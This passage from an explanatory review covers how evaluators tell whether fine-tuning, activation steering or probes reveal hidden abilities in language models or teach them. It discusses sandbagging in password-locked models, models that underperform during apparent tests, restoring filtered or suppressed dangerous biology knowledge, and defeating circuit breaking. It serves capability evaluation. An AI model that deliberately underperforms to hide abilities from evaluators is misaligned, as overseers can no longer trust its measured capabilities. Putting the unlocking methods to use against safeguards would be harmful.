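*Bits That Count* (2026), a companion paper, tests these ideas on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had an ability, a few bits from a single example were often enough to bring out much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information. Donoway and colleagues report that, as expected, EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited an ability and rose at first when training taught one, in models with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters.

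In the most convincing test, the researchers taught models a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign, before fine-tuning them on a task that used it. These models needed 10 to 100 times less information to learn the task than models that hadn't been taught the skill, and their EDL followed the pattern for elicitation rather than teaching. As with the password-locked models, the researchers knew which models had the ability because they had put it there.

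Training only a small set of added weights also began to do worse than full fine-tuning at different points for the two kinds of training. The threshold was about 0.01 to 0.1 bits absorbed per trained parameter when training elicited an ability, and above 1 bit per parameter when it taught a new one. Donoway and colleagues have no theory that explains these figures.

In many real cases, as with gpt-oss, a model will have part of an ability before fine-tuning and learn the rest from it. A single EDL figure for such a model would show roughly how much it had learnt, but not which parts of its final performance depended on the new information.

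### How learning a format can look like elicitation

Many tests require answers in a particular form, which models learn quickly. Even if a model lacks the knowledge a test is meant to measure, this early progress can make it look as though training is revealing that knowledge.

Suppose a model is fine-tuned to answer four-option questions in the form "The answer is B". It can only guess evenly among the options, so its loss on each letter is 2 bits. The unfamiliar opening words add 6 bits of loss on the first example and almost none after that. Over 20 examples, the losses total 46 bits. The final loss is 2 bits per example, or 40 bits over 20 examples, so the EDL is 6 bits. With 200 examples, it would still be 6 bits. The EDL is small and the EDL per example falls as examples are added, just as would happen with a hidden ability, even though the model still answers no better than chance.

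If the researchers score only the letter, the EDL is zero, which correctly shows that the model has learnt nothing about the subject. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. This is easy for a multiple-choice test but harder for a laboratory plan or a computer program, where form and content are difficult to separate.

Learning a format can also reveal a real ability. A model that picks the right option but writes out its text instead of its letter will fail an automatic test. Once a few examples have taught it to write the letter, its score will rise because the test now counts its correct answers. An evaluator can distinguish this model from one that has learnt only the format by checking whether its letters are correct more often than chance.

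EDL also depends on how the researchers train the model. Suppose they train model A again with much smaller adjustments after each example, and its loss now falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over 100 examples. Its average loss is 1.1, so its EDL is 100 × (1.1 − 0.2) = 90 bits, 50 times the earlier figure, although the model had the same ability at the start. Donoway and colleagues regard this as a real difference in how efficiently the two procedures extract information. An EDL figure is therefore useful to an evaluator only when compared with others from the same training method. Their analysis covers only training on example answers, so it does not directly apply to the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used on gpt-oss.

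### Models that never learnt the material

A gain from fine-tuning is easier to interpret if the evaluator also gives the same training to a model that lacks the relevant knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models in *Deep Ignorance* by removing text about dangerous biology before training. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two keywords from a list, which was about 8% of the main training set. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, including one on the unfiltered text for comparison.

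They tested biological knowledge that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. They tried to restore this knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific text on the missing topics, for up to 10,000 steps. The models resisted this fine-tuning far better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Earlier safeguards of that kind had usually failed within several hundred steps.

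A single demonstration could restore a hidden coding ability in the password-locked models, but thousands of training steps on relevant text did not fully teach a model knowledge it had never acquired. The comparison is imperfect because the first case concerns a skill and the second concerns hundreds of facts, which no single demonstration could contain.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on general Wikipedia text instead of text about dangerous biology, so the training could hardly have taught the missing material. The filtered models' scores did not change. But after the same training, models treated with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, quickly showed the dangerous knowledge again, so they must still have had it. Greenblatt and colleagues had seen a weaker sign of this when they trained locked models on more of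 the weak model's answers and scores rose slightly on two of four tasks.

Training on unrelated material is one of the clearest ways to separate elicitation from teaching. If a model's biology score rises after fine-tuning on medieval history, the training did not teach it biology. If the score does not rise, the result is less informative, because unrelated training may fail to reveal a well-hidden ability.

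Some score gains reflect neither hidden nor new knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer on their original biology test would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which they showed the model each option separately and compared the probabilities it gave them. Attacks on the filtered models' internal activations raised their multiple-choice scores but did not work on this version, perhaps because the models had learnt tricks for choosing between options.

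An experiment with false information supports the same conclusion. O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on documents full of deliberate errors about biology, hoping to make the missing knowledge harder to restore, but the models' scores often rose. Incorrect documents should not teach correct facts, so the researchers suspect that the training made the models better at exploiting patterns in the test. Without a second kind of test, an evaluator could mistake such a gain for the return of a hidden ability.

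The filtered models still did well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage that contained the answer. By Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, this is not a latent capability, because the prompt provides the knowledge the model lacks. But an attacker who has the right papers and a model that can read them may not care about the difference. None of the defences O'Brien and colleagues tried worked when they combined fine-tuning with such passages.

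### Forecasting what later models will do

Fine-tuning may also show what future models will be able to do without it. On some tests, small models score no better than chance, and scores begin to rise only once models reach a certain level of general ability, a pattern researchers call emergence. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning lowers the level at which scores begin to rise, and that more fine-tuning data lowers it further.

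They measured general ability by pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. For each amount of fine-tuning data, they fitted

score = A × max(E − loss, 0) + B

The score stays at B until the loss falls below E, the point of emergence, and then rises at a rate set by A. They modelled E as k(log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and estimated k, α and C from the data. To predict when a model would succeed from a prompt alone, they set D to the few examples in the prompt.

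They tried this on copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, saved at different stages of training, all of which scored at or near chance when prompted. They then checked the forecasts against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the predicted point of emergence was close to the real one. On MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems), the method predicted emergence from models trained with about a quarter of the computation that the first successful model needed. On tests of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half.

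Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult programming test. Prompted LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters solved almost none of its problems. After fine-tuning these models, the researchers predicted that a prompted LLaMA 2 model would begin to solve the problems at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

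A forecast based on fine-tuning can succeed whether or not the weaker model already had the ability. Fine-tuning might have revealed an ability that prompts could not yet elicit, as seems to have happened with Park and colleagues' image generators, or it might have taught the ability, with models closer to emergence learning it from fewer examples. The score would follow the same curve in both cases, and Snell and colleagues do not settle which one occurred. Someone deciding whether the current model is dangerous needs to know, though a developer who wants only a warning may not.

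The method also requires suitable training examples, which are easier to find for school mathematics than for a long cyberattack. Snell and colleagues note that fine-tuning may work less well when a task combines many skills, as tasks for AI agents often do. Their longest successful forecast covered about a fourfold increase in computation, whereas OpenAI had forecast performance across a thousandfold increase for abilities that models already show to some degree.

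### How chance limits these forecasts

Two models of the same size can learn different things from the same data because training begins with random parameter values and usually presents the data in a random order. Both depend on a number called the seed. Developers of large models rarely repeat a full training run with another seed because it would cost too much.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models from 200 seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The chance of a model being in the successful group rose gradually with size, but someone who trained only one model at each size could see a sudden jump in performance.

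Suppose 30% of training runs produce a certain ability at one model size and 80% do at the next size up. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 56% chance of seeing the smaller model fail and the larger one succeed. The developer might then conclude that only the larger size can support the ability, although 30% of training runs at the smaller size would have produced it.

To study this in language models without full training runs, Zhao and colleagues replaced the last layers of Qwen2.5 models with random values and trained each model again, using 80 different seeds. The training text was mostly news, with 10% MMLU questions. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU. Some of the 500-million-parameter models scored near zero because they did not give valid answers, while others gave valid answers and scored 25% or more. All of the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25%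 or above. The low-scoring models therefore differed from the rest mainly in whether they had learnt the answer format. This is better evidence that chance affects what a test can detect than that chance affects what a model knows.

The two groups remained when the researchers measured the probability of the correct answers instead of counting how many were right, so the scoring alone did not produce them. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds for each size. Abilities appeared suddenly and at unpredictable times during training, when a model learnt to attend to the parts of the text that mattered for the task.

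Snell and colleagues fitted their main forecasts to copies from a single training run. Their margins of error cover uncertainty in fitting the curve, but not variation between random seeds. The forecasts did match separate runs of two larger models, so chance cannot have mattered much in those cases. It should matter most near the point of emergence, which the forecasts are meant to locate, because some runs succeed there and others fail. A safer forecast would give the probability that a model of a certain size will have the ability, and its likely performance if it does.

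Zhao and colleagues offer another explanation of why fine-tuning makes abilities emerge earlier. Small models may be large enough to learn the task but see too few examples of it in ordinary training. If so, fine-tuning supplies the missing examples and teaches the ability. Chance could affect that training too, so an evaluator who fine-tunes a model once and sees no improvement should repeat the training with other random seeds before concluding that the ability is absent.

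## Does activation steering reveal an ability or supply it?

Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill by changing its weights. Activation steering does not change the weights, so if a steered model does something it could not do before, it probably had the skill already. But steering still changes the model's activations, so researchers need to show that this change did not supply the skill itself.

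In the usual method, h + αv, the activation h and the direction v are both lists of numbers, often several thousand long. To find v, researchers collect pairs of texts that differ in the trait they want to change. For refusal, they might pair each request with a reply that refuses and a reply that complies. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, gives the calculation as

v = average of (h⁺ − h⁻)

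where h⁺ is the activation for the text that shows the trait and h⁻ is the activation for the text that doesn't. Suppose each activation has only two numbers. In one pair, h⁺ is (5, 1) and h⁻ is (1, 2), a difference of (4, −1). In another, h⁺ is (2, 7) and h⁻ is (0, 6), a difference of (2, 1). The average is (3, 0). The second number varied with the subject of each pair and cancelled out, so v holds only what the pairs had in common.

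Raj used such directions to steer four models towards and away from seven traits, including refusal and flattery. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the answer that showed the trait by an average of 12 percentage points in the intended direction. Steering had almost no effect with random directions of the same length, or with directions computed after Raj randomly swapped the two texts in some pairs. Learned directions can therefore change a model's tendencies, but it is harder to show that they can uncover its abilities.

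### A picture that the prompt cannot yet produce

Park and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that an ability can exist before a prompt brings it out. They trained image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked them to draw small blue ones. They used 2,048 tiny pictures of each kind, repeated the training five times and tested copies of the models saved during training.

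These generators do not read words. Their input is a list of numbers for colour and size. One part of the network converts this list into an embedding, h, and the rest of the network draws a picture from it. Park and colleagues asked each saved copy for a small blue circle in three ways. They gave it the ordinary input. They gave it an exaggerated input, with a stronger blue than any in training. And they left the input alone but changed the embedding:

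h′ = h + αh_blue − βh_large

Here h_blue and h_large are the parts of h that lie along the directions for blue and for large size, respectively. The researchers tried four values each of α and β, and used a separate classifier to label the colour and size of the results.

In all five runs, changing the embedding produced small blue circles from about 6,000 training steps onward. The exaggerated input began to work at about the same time. The ordinary input worked in only some of the runs, starting at about 8,000 steps.

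None of the methods worked much earlier than 6,000 training steps, which is the best evidence that the intervention did not supply the ability. If adding "blue" and subtracting "large" were enough to produce the picture, the same change should also have worked on earlier versions of the model.

The early failures might only mean that the directions were still poor, since they came from each copy's own embedding. To help answer this objection, Park and colleagues took the part of the fully trained network that computes the embedding and put it into copies from earlier in training. In some runs, these copies then drew small blue circles from the ordinary input, but only from about the time that the other interventions began to work. A finished embedding was not enough for an earlier copy, so the part that draws must also have had something to learn. The swap failed in other runs. It seems to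 work only in runs where the finished model responds to the ordinary input, since otherwise the finished embedding is itself faulty.

The exaggerated input that succeeded, an unusually strong blue, repeats the request without showing how to fulfil it, so it is arguably a reasonable prompt in Greenblatt and colleagues' sense. If so, the generators had the ability from about 6,000 steps, even by that stricter definition.

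Park and colleagues then tried photographs of faces. They trained a generator on men with hats, men without hats and women without hats, then asked it for women with hats. The ordinary input never worked in two million training steps, and the generator tended to draw women without hats. Changing the embedding did produce women with hats, and accuracy rose at around 500,000 steps. Someone who tested this model only with ordinary inputs would have concluded at every stage that it lacked the ability.

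Incomplete labels also seem to delay when ordinary inputs start to work. In an experiment with coloured shapes, the researchers removed the colour from half of the labels for red triangles and then asked the model for blue triangles. Exaggerated inputs worked in all five runs after about 1,000 training steps, but ordinary inputs still failed in three after 2,000.

Unlike psychologists who study infants, the researchers could strengthen a representation directly and watch the result change. But the ability was very simple, combining two properties that the model had already seen separately. Park and colleagues acknowledge that their concepts were simple, that most of their data were synthetic and that they assumed each concept corresponds to a straight direction. Real concepts often depend on one another. A plan for a cyberattack has many parts that must come in the right order, and nobody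 has shown that a language model goes through a similar stage with such an ability.

### Unlocking a model by setting one coordinate

For language models, the clearest tests use password-locked models, which researchers already know have the ability. *The Elicitation Game* reported that adding a steering vector failed to unlock them. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, succeeded with a different operation.

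They recorded a locked model's activations on about 40 questions, with and without the password, and took the average difference as the direction v, scaled to a length of 1. They then replaced each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·v)v + t\*v

The product h·v is the activation's coordinate along v, or how far it lies in that direction. The formula replaces this coordinate with t\*, the average coordinate when the password is present, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Le and colleagues call the set of activations with the password the "honest reference".

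In one model with 1.5 billion parameters, the coordinate was about −28 without the password and 68 with it. As the researchers raised it, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, at roughly 31, then rose steeply and levelled off. This helps to explain why simpler methods often fail. Adding 30 to −28 would bring the coordinate only to 2, and setting it to zero would also leave it well below 31. In a model with 32 billion parameters, setting the coordinate to zero recovered 6% of the gap between the scores with and without the password, while setting it to the reference value recovered 94%.

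The researchers changed five layers in each model, chosen by searching for those that brought the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones. In Llama-3-8B, changing those five recovered the whole gap, but changing all of the roughly 23 candidate layers recovered only 45% of it.

| Test | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Eleven password-locked models, multiple-choice questions | 94% to 101% |
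| The same models, with a random direction | 0% to 1% |
| Two locked Mistral models from the earlier study | 94% and 99% |
| A locked Gemma-2-9B from the earlier study | 44% |
| Three locked coding models, writing programs | 92% to 105% |
| A locked general-purpose model, writing programs | 39% |
| Models rewarded for choosing wrong answers during apparent tests | 95% to 101% |
| A similar model that wrote its answers freely | Little or nothing in three of four runs |
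| A password lock with circuit breaking added | −11% |

A figure above 100% means the steered model scored slightly higher than it did with the password. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103% on the same eleven models, so steering did about as well without changing any weights.

The weaker results are just as informative, because those models also had the ability. Le and colleagues recovered 99% of the gap in a Gemma-2-9B they had locked themselves, so the 44% for the other lock probably reflects how its makers built it. In the general-purpose model that wrote programs, steering with the password present reduced the share of problems solved by 22 percentage points.

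The technique failed on a locked model that had also undergone circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing, though the model could still answer well when it received the password. Le and colleagues suggest that the scrambling happens again each time the model processes text, which undoes any fixed change made earlier in the network. On another team's circuit-broken model, steering seemed to recover 89% of the gap when the researchers scored multiple-choice answers by the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote its answers out, much of the text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35% once the researchers required coherent answers.

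### What one vector can contain

In the successful cases, the steering probably did not supply the answers, because it used the same v and t\* for every question. A model merely pushed towards answering "C" would score about 25% on a four-option test with evenly spread answers. The steered models scored nearly as well as they did with the password, so they must have been choosing different answers to different questions.

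A test of steering therefore needs questions whose right answers differ from one another, just as McGarrigle and Donaldson's teddy bear test needed trials in which the number of counters really changed.

The vectors used in steering can hold many answers, contrary to a common argument for the method. An activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers. At 16 bits each, a vector of that length can hold 65,536 bits, and the answers to 100 four-option questions take up only 200. If researchers adjusted a vector until it gave the best possible score on those 100 questions, the network might be able to get the answers from the vector.

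The source of the vector rules this out. Le and colleagues computed it from one set of questions and tested it on another, including questions on a different subject. A vector computed from school science questions brought out hidden answers about hazardous biology, which the school questions could not have contained. In their smallest model, vectors from a different subject recovered an average of 98% of the gap, compared with 99% for vectors from the same subject.

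A fixed vector can still carry an instruction, such as "answer correctly" or "make it blue". This does not undermine the result, because a reasonable prompt carries an instruction too.

Steering is more of a problem when a single output can pass the test. Suppose an evaluator steers a model and asks it whether each of 50 programs contains a security flaw, and all 50 do. A vector that pushes the model towards "yes" would produce a perfect score even if the model could not detect security flaws. Adding 50 programs without flaws would lower that score to 50%. Similarly, if the test asks only for the name of one chemical, a vector could make that name more likely whether or not the model had learned what the chemical is for.

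Some instructions fall between these cases. "Check each step before going on" contains no answers, but knowing when to check is part of being good at mathematics. If a user could give the same instruction in a prompt, it seems fair to count the ability as the model's own. This is less clear when a more capable model has to give the instruction at exactly the right moments.

### Steering with help from a better model

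Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested such an arrangement in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They wanted to know what reasoning models, which write out long chains of working, learn that their base models lack. They found between 5 and 15 kinds of reasoning step in each reasoning model, such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal, and trained a vector to bring out each kind in the base model.

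The base model then wrote the solution while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add, and a small additional network set its strength.

When the reasoning model had learnt by reinforcement learning, steering the base model closed about 76% of the gap between the two on mathematics problems. In one pair of 32-billion-parameter models, the base model solved 69.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, the steered base model 95.5% and the reasoning model 97.2%. When the reasoning models had instead learnt from another model's demonstrations, steering closed only about 11% of the gap. This fits Li and Liu's argument that demonstrations can create abilities and reinforcement learning may only elicit them. However, the researchers acknowledge that they may have failed to find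 good vectors for the second group.

The vectors mattered. When Venhoff and colleagues replaced them with random directions of the same length, the base model did worse than with no steering. Choosing at random among the real vectors recovered 20% to 28% of the gap in the two pairs they tested, compared with about 77% for the full method.

In the successful pairs, steering affected only about 5% to 12% of the tokens. So few interventions, with so few vectors, could in principle still carry the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that they could not. If researchers steer 50 tokens of a 500-token solution and choose one of 15 vectors each time, their choices can convey up to 195 bits, and a three-digit answer needs only about 10. However, vectors for general steps such as checking are unlikely to convey a number in this way.

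The experiment is good evidence that the base models could carry out the individual steps. It is weaker evidence that they could already solve the problems, because the reasoning model determined when to use each step. An evaluator could not use this method to find an ability that no available model shows, because the guide must be a model that already has the ability. But the method could suggest that a model is close to having an ability, and that a modest amount of reinforcement learning might be enough for the model to gain it.

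### Switching parts of a model off

An intervention is less likely to supply the answer itself if it only removes something from the model. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) took this approach with attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another.

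Researchers gave four models the same questions under two kinds of prompt, one that asked for correct answers and one that gave the model a reason to sandbag, or answer wrongly on purpose. They then measured how closely each attention head's activity varied with that of the others. Heads whose activity normally varied together did so less when the models were sandbagging. The researchers picked the heads with the largest drop and set their output to zero at the last token of the prompt.

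In all four models, switching off the selected heads recovered more of the hidden performance than switching off the same number of random heads did on average. It reduced accuracy on honest answers by at most 1.25 percentage points. Setting a head's output to zero adds no information about any question, so the correct answers must have come from the rest of the network.

Switching off heads helped some models more than others. In gpt-oss-20b, adding this to prefilling (writing the opening of the model's answer) raised the MMLU score from 42% to 59%. In Qwen3-32B, it made almost no difference because prefilling alone had already raised the score to 68%. In two password-locked models, switching off heads added at most 1.4 points to either prefilling or worked examples. Removing a signal gives cleaner evidence than adding one, but so far it has been less effective against locks created by training.

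### Pathways that the model does not normally use

Steering can also work by switching on a dormant pathway, a part of the network that could affect the output but ordinarily does not. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that changing an activation along one direction can do this.

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. When the model is honest, x is 2, and when it is sandbagging, x is 0. Later layers use only y, which is 0 in both cases. Researchers who search for a direction that changes the output might settle on one that points equally along x and y. The honest activation, (2, 0), has a coordinate of √2 in that direction, and the sandbagging activation, (0, 0), has a coordinate of 0. Setting the sandbagging activation's coordinate to √2 turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The output changes because y is now 1, a value it never has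 when the model runs normally. The researchers would wrongly conclude that they had found the difference between honesty and sandbagging.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that replacing the whole activation leaves the dormant part unchanged. In the example, copying the honest activation (2, 0) into the sandbagging run keeps y at 0, so the output stays the same. If steering along one direction works but copying the whole honest activation doesn't, the network does not produce the steering effect by itself.

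Le and colleagues describe their operation as equivalent to the kind Makelov and colleagues studied, so the warning applies to it. But Le and colleagues used the average difference between honest and sandbagging activations instead of searching for whatever direction changed the output. In the example, that difference is (2, 0), which does not change y, so their method should avoid this version of the problem.

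A dormant pathway also matters less to an evaluator than to someone trying to explain how a model works, because an evaluator looking for a latent capability expects to find something the model does not normally use. If switching on a dormant pathway lets a model solve many new and varied problems, the means of solving them must be in its weights. The pathway might instead produce only one kind of output, but varied test questions would expose this. Whether anyone could exploit the ability depends largely on whether they have the model's weights.

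### When there is no honest reference

Le and colleagues knew what value to give the coordinate because they had the password. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding an ability has no password and may never have seen the model use the ability. An evaluator who had a trustworthy example of honest behaviour would already know much of what they were trying to find out.

In a small model locked on both school science and hazardous knowledge, Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password and recovered only about 28% of the gap. Niyigaba and colleagues also worked without the password when choosing which heads to switch off in locked models, which may be one reason their gains there were so small.

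Directions transferred well from school science to biology, but the researchers had locked their models on both subjects. If a model hides what it knows about biology and answers honestly about everything else, an evaluator can't get a reference from a harmless subject like school science, because the model's answers there include no sandbagging to compare with the honest ones.

Another option is to derive the steering direction by comparing the model's activations when it is told to answer badly with those when it answers honestly. This also failed, recovering roughly 0% of the gap in password-locked models. Instructed underperformance and password-locking used almost unrelated directions, and a naturally hidden ability might use yet another. Directions taken from a separately trained model with the same kind of lock recovered 48% to 76% of the gap, but an evaluator would first have to know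 what kind of lock to imitate.

The most promising route may be to collect a few rare successes. Le and colleagues needed only two to five pairs of honest and sandbagging activations to find a good direction. If a model writes a working program in five attempts out of a thousand, those five might serve as a reference. The successes would have to be real, though, because five correct guesses on a multiple-choice test would reveal nothing about honest behaviour.

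All of this assumes that something is suppressing the ability. Nothing was suppressing it in Park and colleagues' generators, and the researchers could intervene because they knew that the missing picture combined a colour and a size. Nobody has a similar list of what makes up the ability to invent a new kind of cyberattack. Le and colleagues did not test any naturally occurring case of sandbagging, so we don't know whether their method would work on one.

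### Why a failed attempt is weak evidence

If steering does not bring out an ability, the evaluator may have used the wrong direction, changed the wrong layers or kept the steering strength below the threshold. Increasing the strength solves only the last problem, and it can damage the abilities that the model needs to complete the test.

Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Performance Gap*, measured such damage with Auto Steer, a commercial tool from Goodfire. They steered two Llama models towards 14 styles, such as humorous or concise, while the models answered MMLU questions. When the prompt requested the style instead, the smaller model scored 66% and the larger one 87%. Steering lowered the scores to 46% and 73% and made the written reasoning much less coherent. Steering the smaller model to be "educational" reduced its score to 25%, about what guessing would achieve.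 The model presumably still knew law and chemistry, but an evaluator who tested it in that state would have found no sign of that knowledge.

Sprejer and colleagues tested one tool at its default strength, and gentler steering might have done less harm. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found a similar trade-off in a broader comparison of 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. As steering became stronger, side effects generally increased along with the intended effect. No activation steering method achieved a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without causing more damage overall. Very weak steering sometimes improved other scores slightly.

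Steering can damage a model in ways that a few standard tests miss. Raj chose steering strengths that were meant to lower scores by no more than three percentage points on any of three benchmarks. The same settings reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, by an average of 10.24 points. That test used only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 conditions, so the average is more reliable than the result for any one setting. Raj had not included mathematics among the abilities to protect, and an evaluator could easily leave out a skill that a hidden ability depends on.

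Damage this large can hide successful steering. Suppose steering removes whatever suppresses an ability, which alone should raise a model's score from 30% to 50%, but also disrupts the model's reasoning enough to lower the score by 20 points. The evaluator would still see a score of 30%.

An evaluator can check whether steering impairs the model by applying the same steering to tasks of similar difficulty that the model performs openly. Le and colleagues did a similar check when they steered models that were already answering honestly and checked that their scores held up. If performance on the open tasks falls sharply, failing to find a hidden ability is very weak evidence that the model lacks it. If performance holds up, the evidence is stronger, but only for abilities that steering in this direction, at these layers and this strength, could have brought out.

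## If a probe can read information from a model, can the model use it?

A probe does not change the model's activations, so unlike steering, it cannot damage an ability. But researchers have to train the probe, and during training it may learn something that the model never learned.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model registers security flaws in programs. The evaluator collects 2,000 programs, labels half of them "flawed" and half "sound", and gives each one to the model. For each program, the evaluator records the model's activation h at one layer, usually at the last token. A linear probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

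score = w·h + b

If the score is above zero, the probe predicts a flaw. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to make the predictions match the labels as closely as possible on, say, 1,400 of the programs. The evaluator trains one probe per layer, uses another 300 programs to choose the best layer, and tests that layer's probe on the last 300.

The probe's accuracy on those 300 programs measures how well a weighted sum of the activations predicts the label. Researchers often report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen flawed program scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

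Neither figure shows what the probe relied on. If the flawed programs tend to be longer, the probe may have learnt to detect length. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) guarded against this kind of shortcut in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*. They asked a small language model whether conclusions followed from premises, and it answered "yes" all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. They then trained a probe on arguments with 29 logical structures and tested it on arguments with a 30th, repeating this until every structure had been held out. The probe's AUROC was 0.964, while counting the words that each conclusion shared with its premises gave only 0.759. But a probe reached 0.817 when the model saw the conclusions without the premises, so part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusions sounded.

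### Has the probe learnt the task itself?

A model's activations may preserve nearly everything about the text it has read, including which words were in it. A powerful probe trained on enough examples could then learn to compute the answer itself. To find out how much a probe can learn by itself, *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave probes a second task with arbitrary labels.

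The real task was to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other parts of speech. For the control task, the researchers gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept that label wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might be an adverb in every sentence. The model could not have learnt these labels, so the probe had to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define

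selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on arbitrary labels

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Real labels | Arbitrary labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real labels, but the large neural network could memorise almost any labels it was given.

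Suppose two probes predict a yes-or-no property of words, so guessing would score 50%. Probe A scores 90% on the real labels and 85% on arbitrary ones, a selectivity of 5. Probe B scores 85% and 55%, a selectivity of 30. Probe A is more accurate, but it is weaker evidence that the model represents the property, because it does almost as well on arbitrary labels. Probe B can barely memorise arbitrary labels, so most of its success on the real ones probably comes from information that is easy to read from the activations.

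Selectivity can also be misleading. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but always has the same label in the control task. A probe can therefore do well on the control task without using context, but the real task requires it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on arbitrary labels and so appeared the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

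Control tasks of this kind also require items that recur, as words do. An evaluator's programs or biology questions mostly appear only once, so memorising arbitrary labels for them would not help a probe label new ones. Evaluators need other controls for such material, such as testing the probe on topics it was not trained on, or training the same probe on a model that lacks the knowledge.

### How much the probe has to learn

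*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much information a probe needs to reach its accuracy.

They imagine that Alice has a set of activations with their labels, and Bob has only the activations. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. She sends the first few in full, and both of them train the same probe on those. The probe's predictions then make the next batch cheaper to send, because a label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits. Alice and Bob retrain the probe on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits is the description length. (Excess description length, which Donoway and colleagues use to study fine-tuning, adds up losses during training in a similar way.)

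Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no labels, and the first ten take 1 bit each to encode. If the activations make the property easy to read, a probe trained on those ten might give the correct label a probability of 0.9 from then on. The other 90 labels would take about 0.15 bits each, bringing the total for all 100 to about 24 bits. If the labels were arbitrary and the probe could only guess, the total would be 100 bits.

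Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tests with a larger neural network as the probe. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents each word without its context, this probe scored 96.3% on the arbitrary labels and 93.7% on the real ones, so selectivity was negative. But the arbitrary labels took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones took 173, so the real labels were much easier to learn from the activations. Across ten versions of the probe on this layer, accuracy was higher for the arbitrary labels in eight, but description length was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

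### Facts that models recognise but do not state

With these checks, a probe can give good evidence that information is present in a model's activations. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether models hold more factual knowledge than their outputs show. They define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones:

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of a right and a wrong answer

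The score can come from the model's output probabilities or its activations. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations gives a clearly higher K than any score based on its output probabilities.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. It is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The example lists two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, giving eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probability of writing each answer ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, so K was 0.375. Its probability of replying "True" when asked whether an answer was correct ranked the right answer higher in five pairs, and a linear probe did so in all eight.

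Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it had not appeared. They trained the probe on other questions, mostly ones the model had answered correctly, so that the activations were likely to contain information the probe could find. For every model and type of question, the probe gave a higher K than any of the three output scores they tried. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

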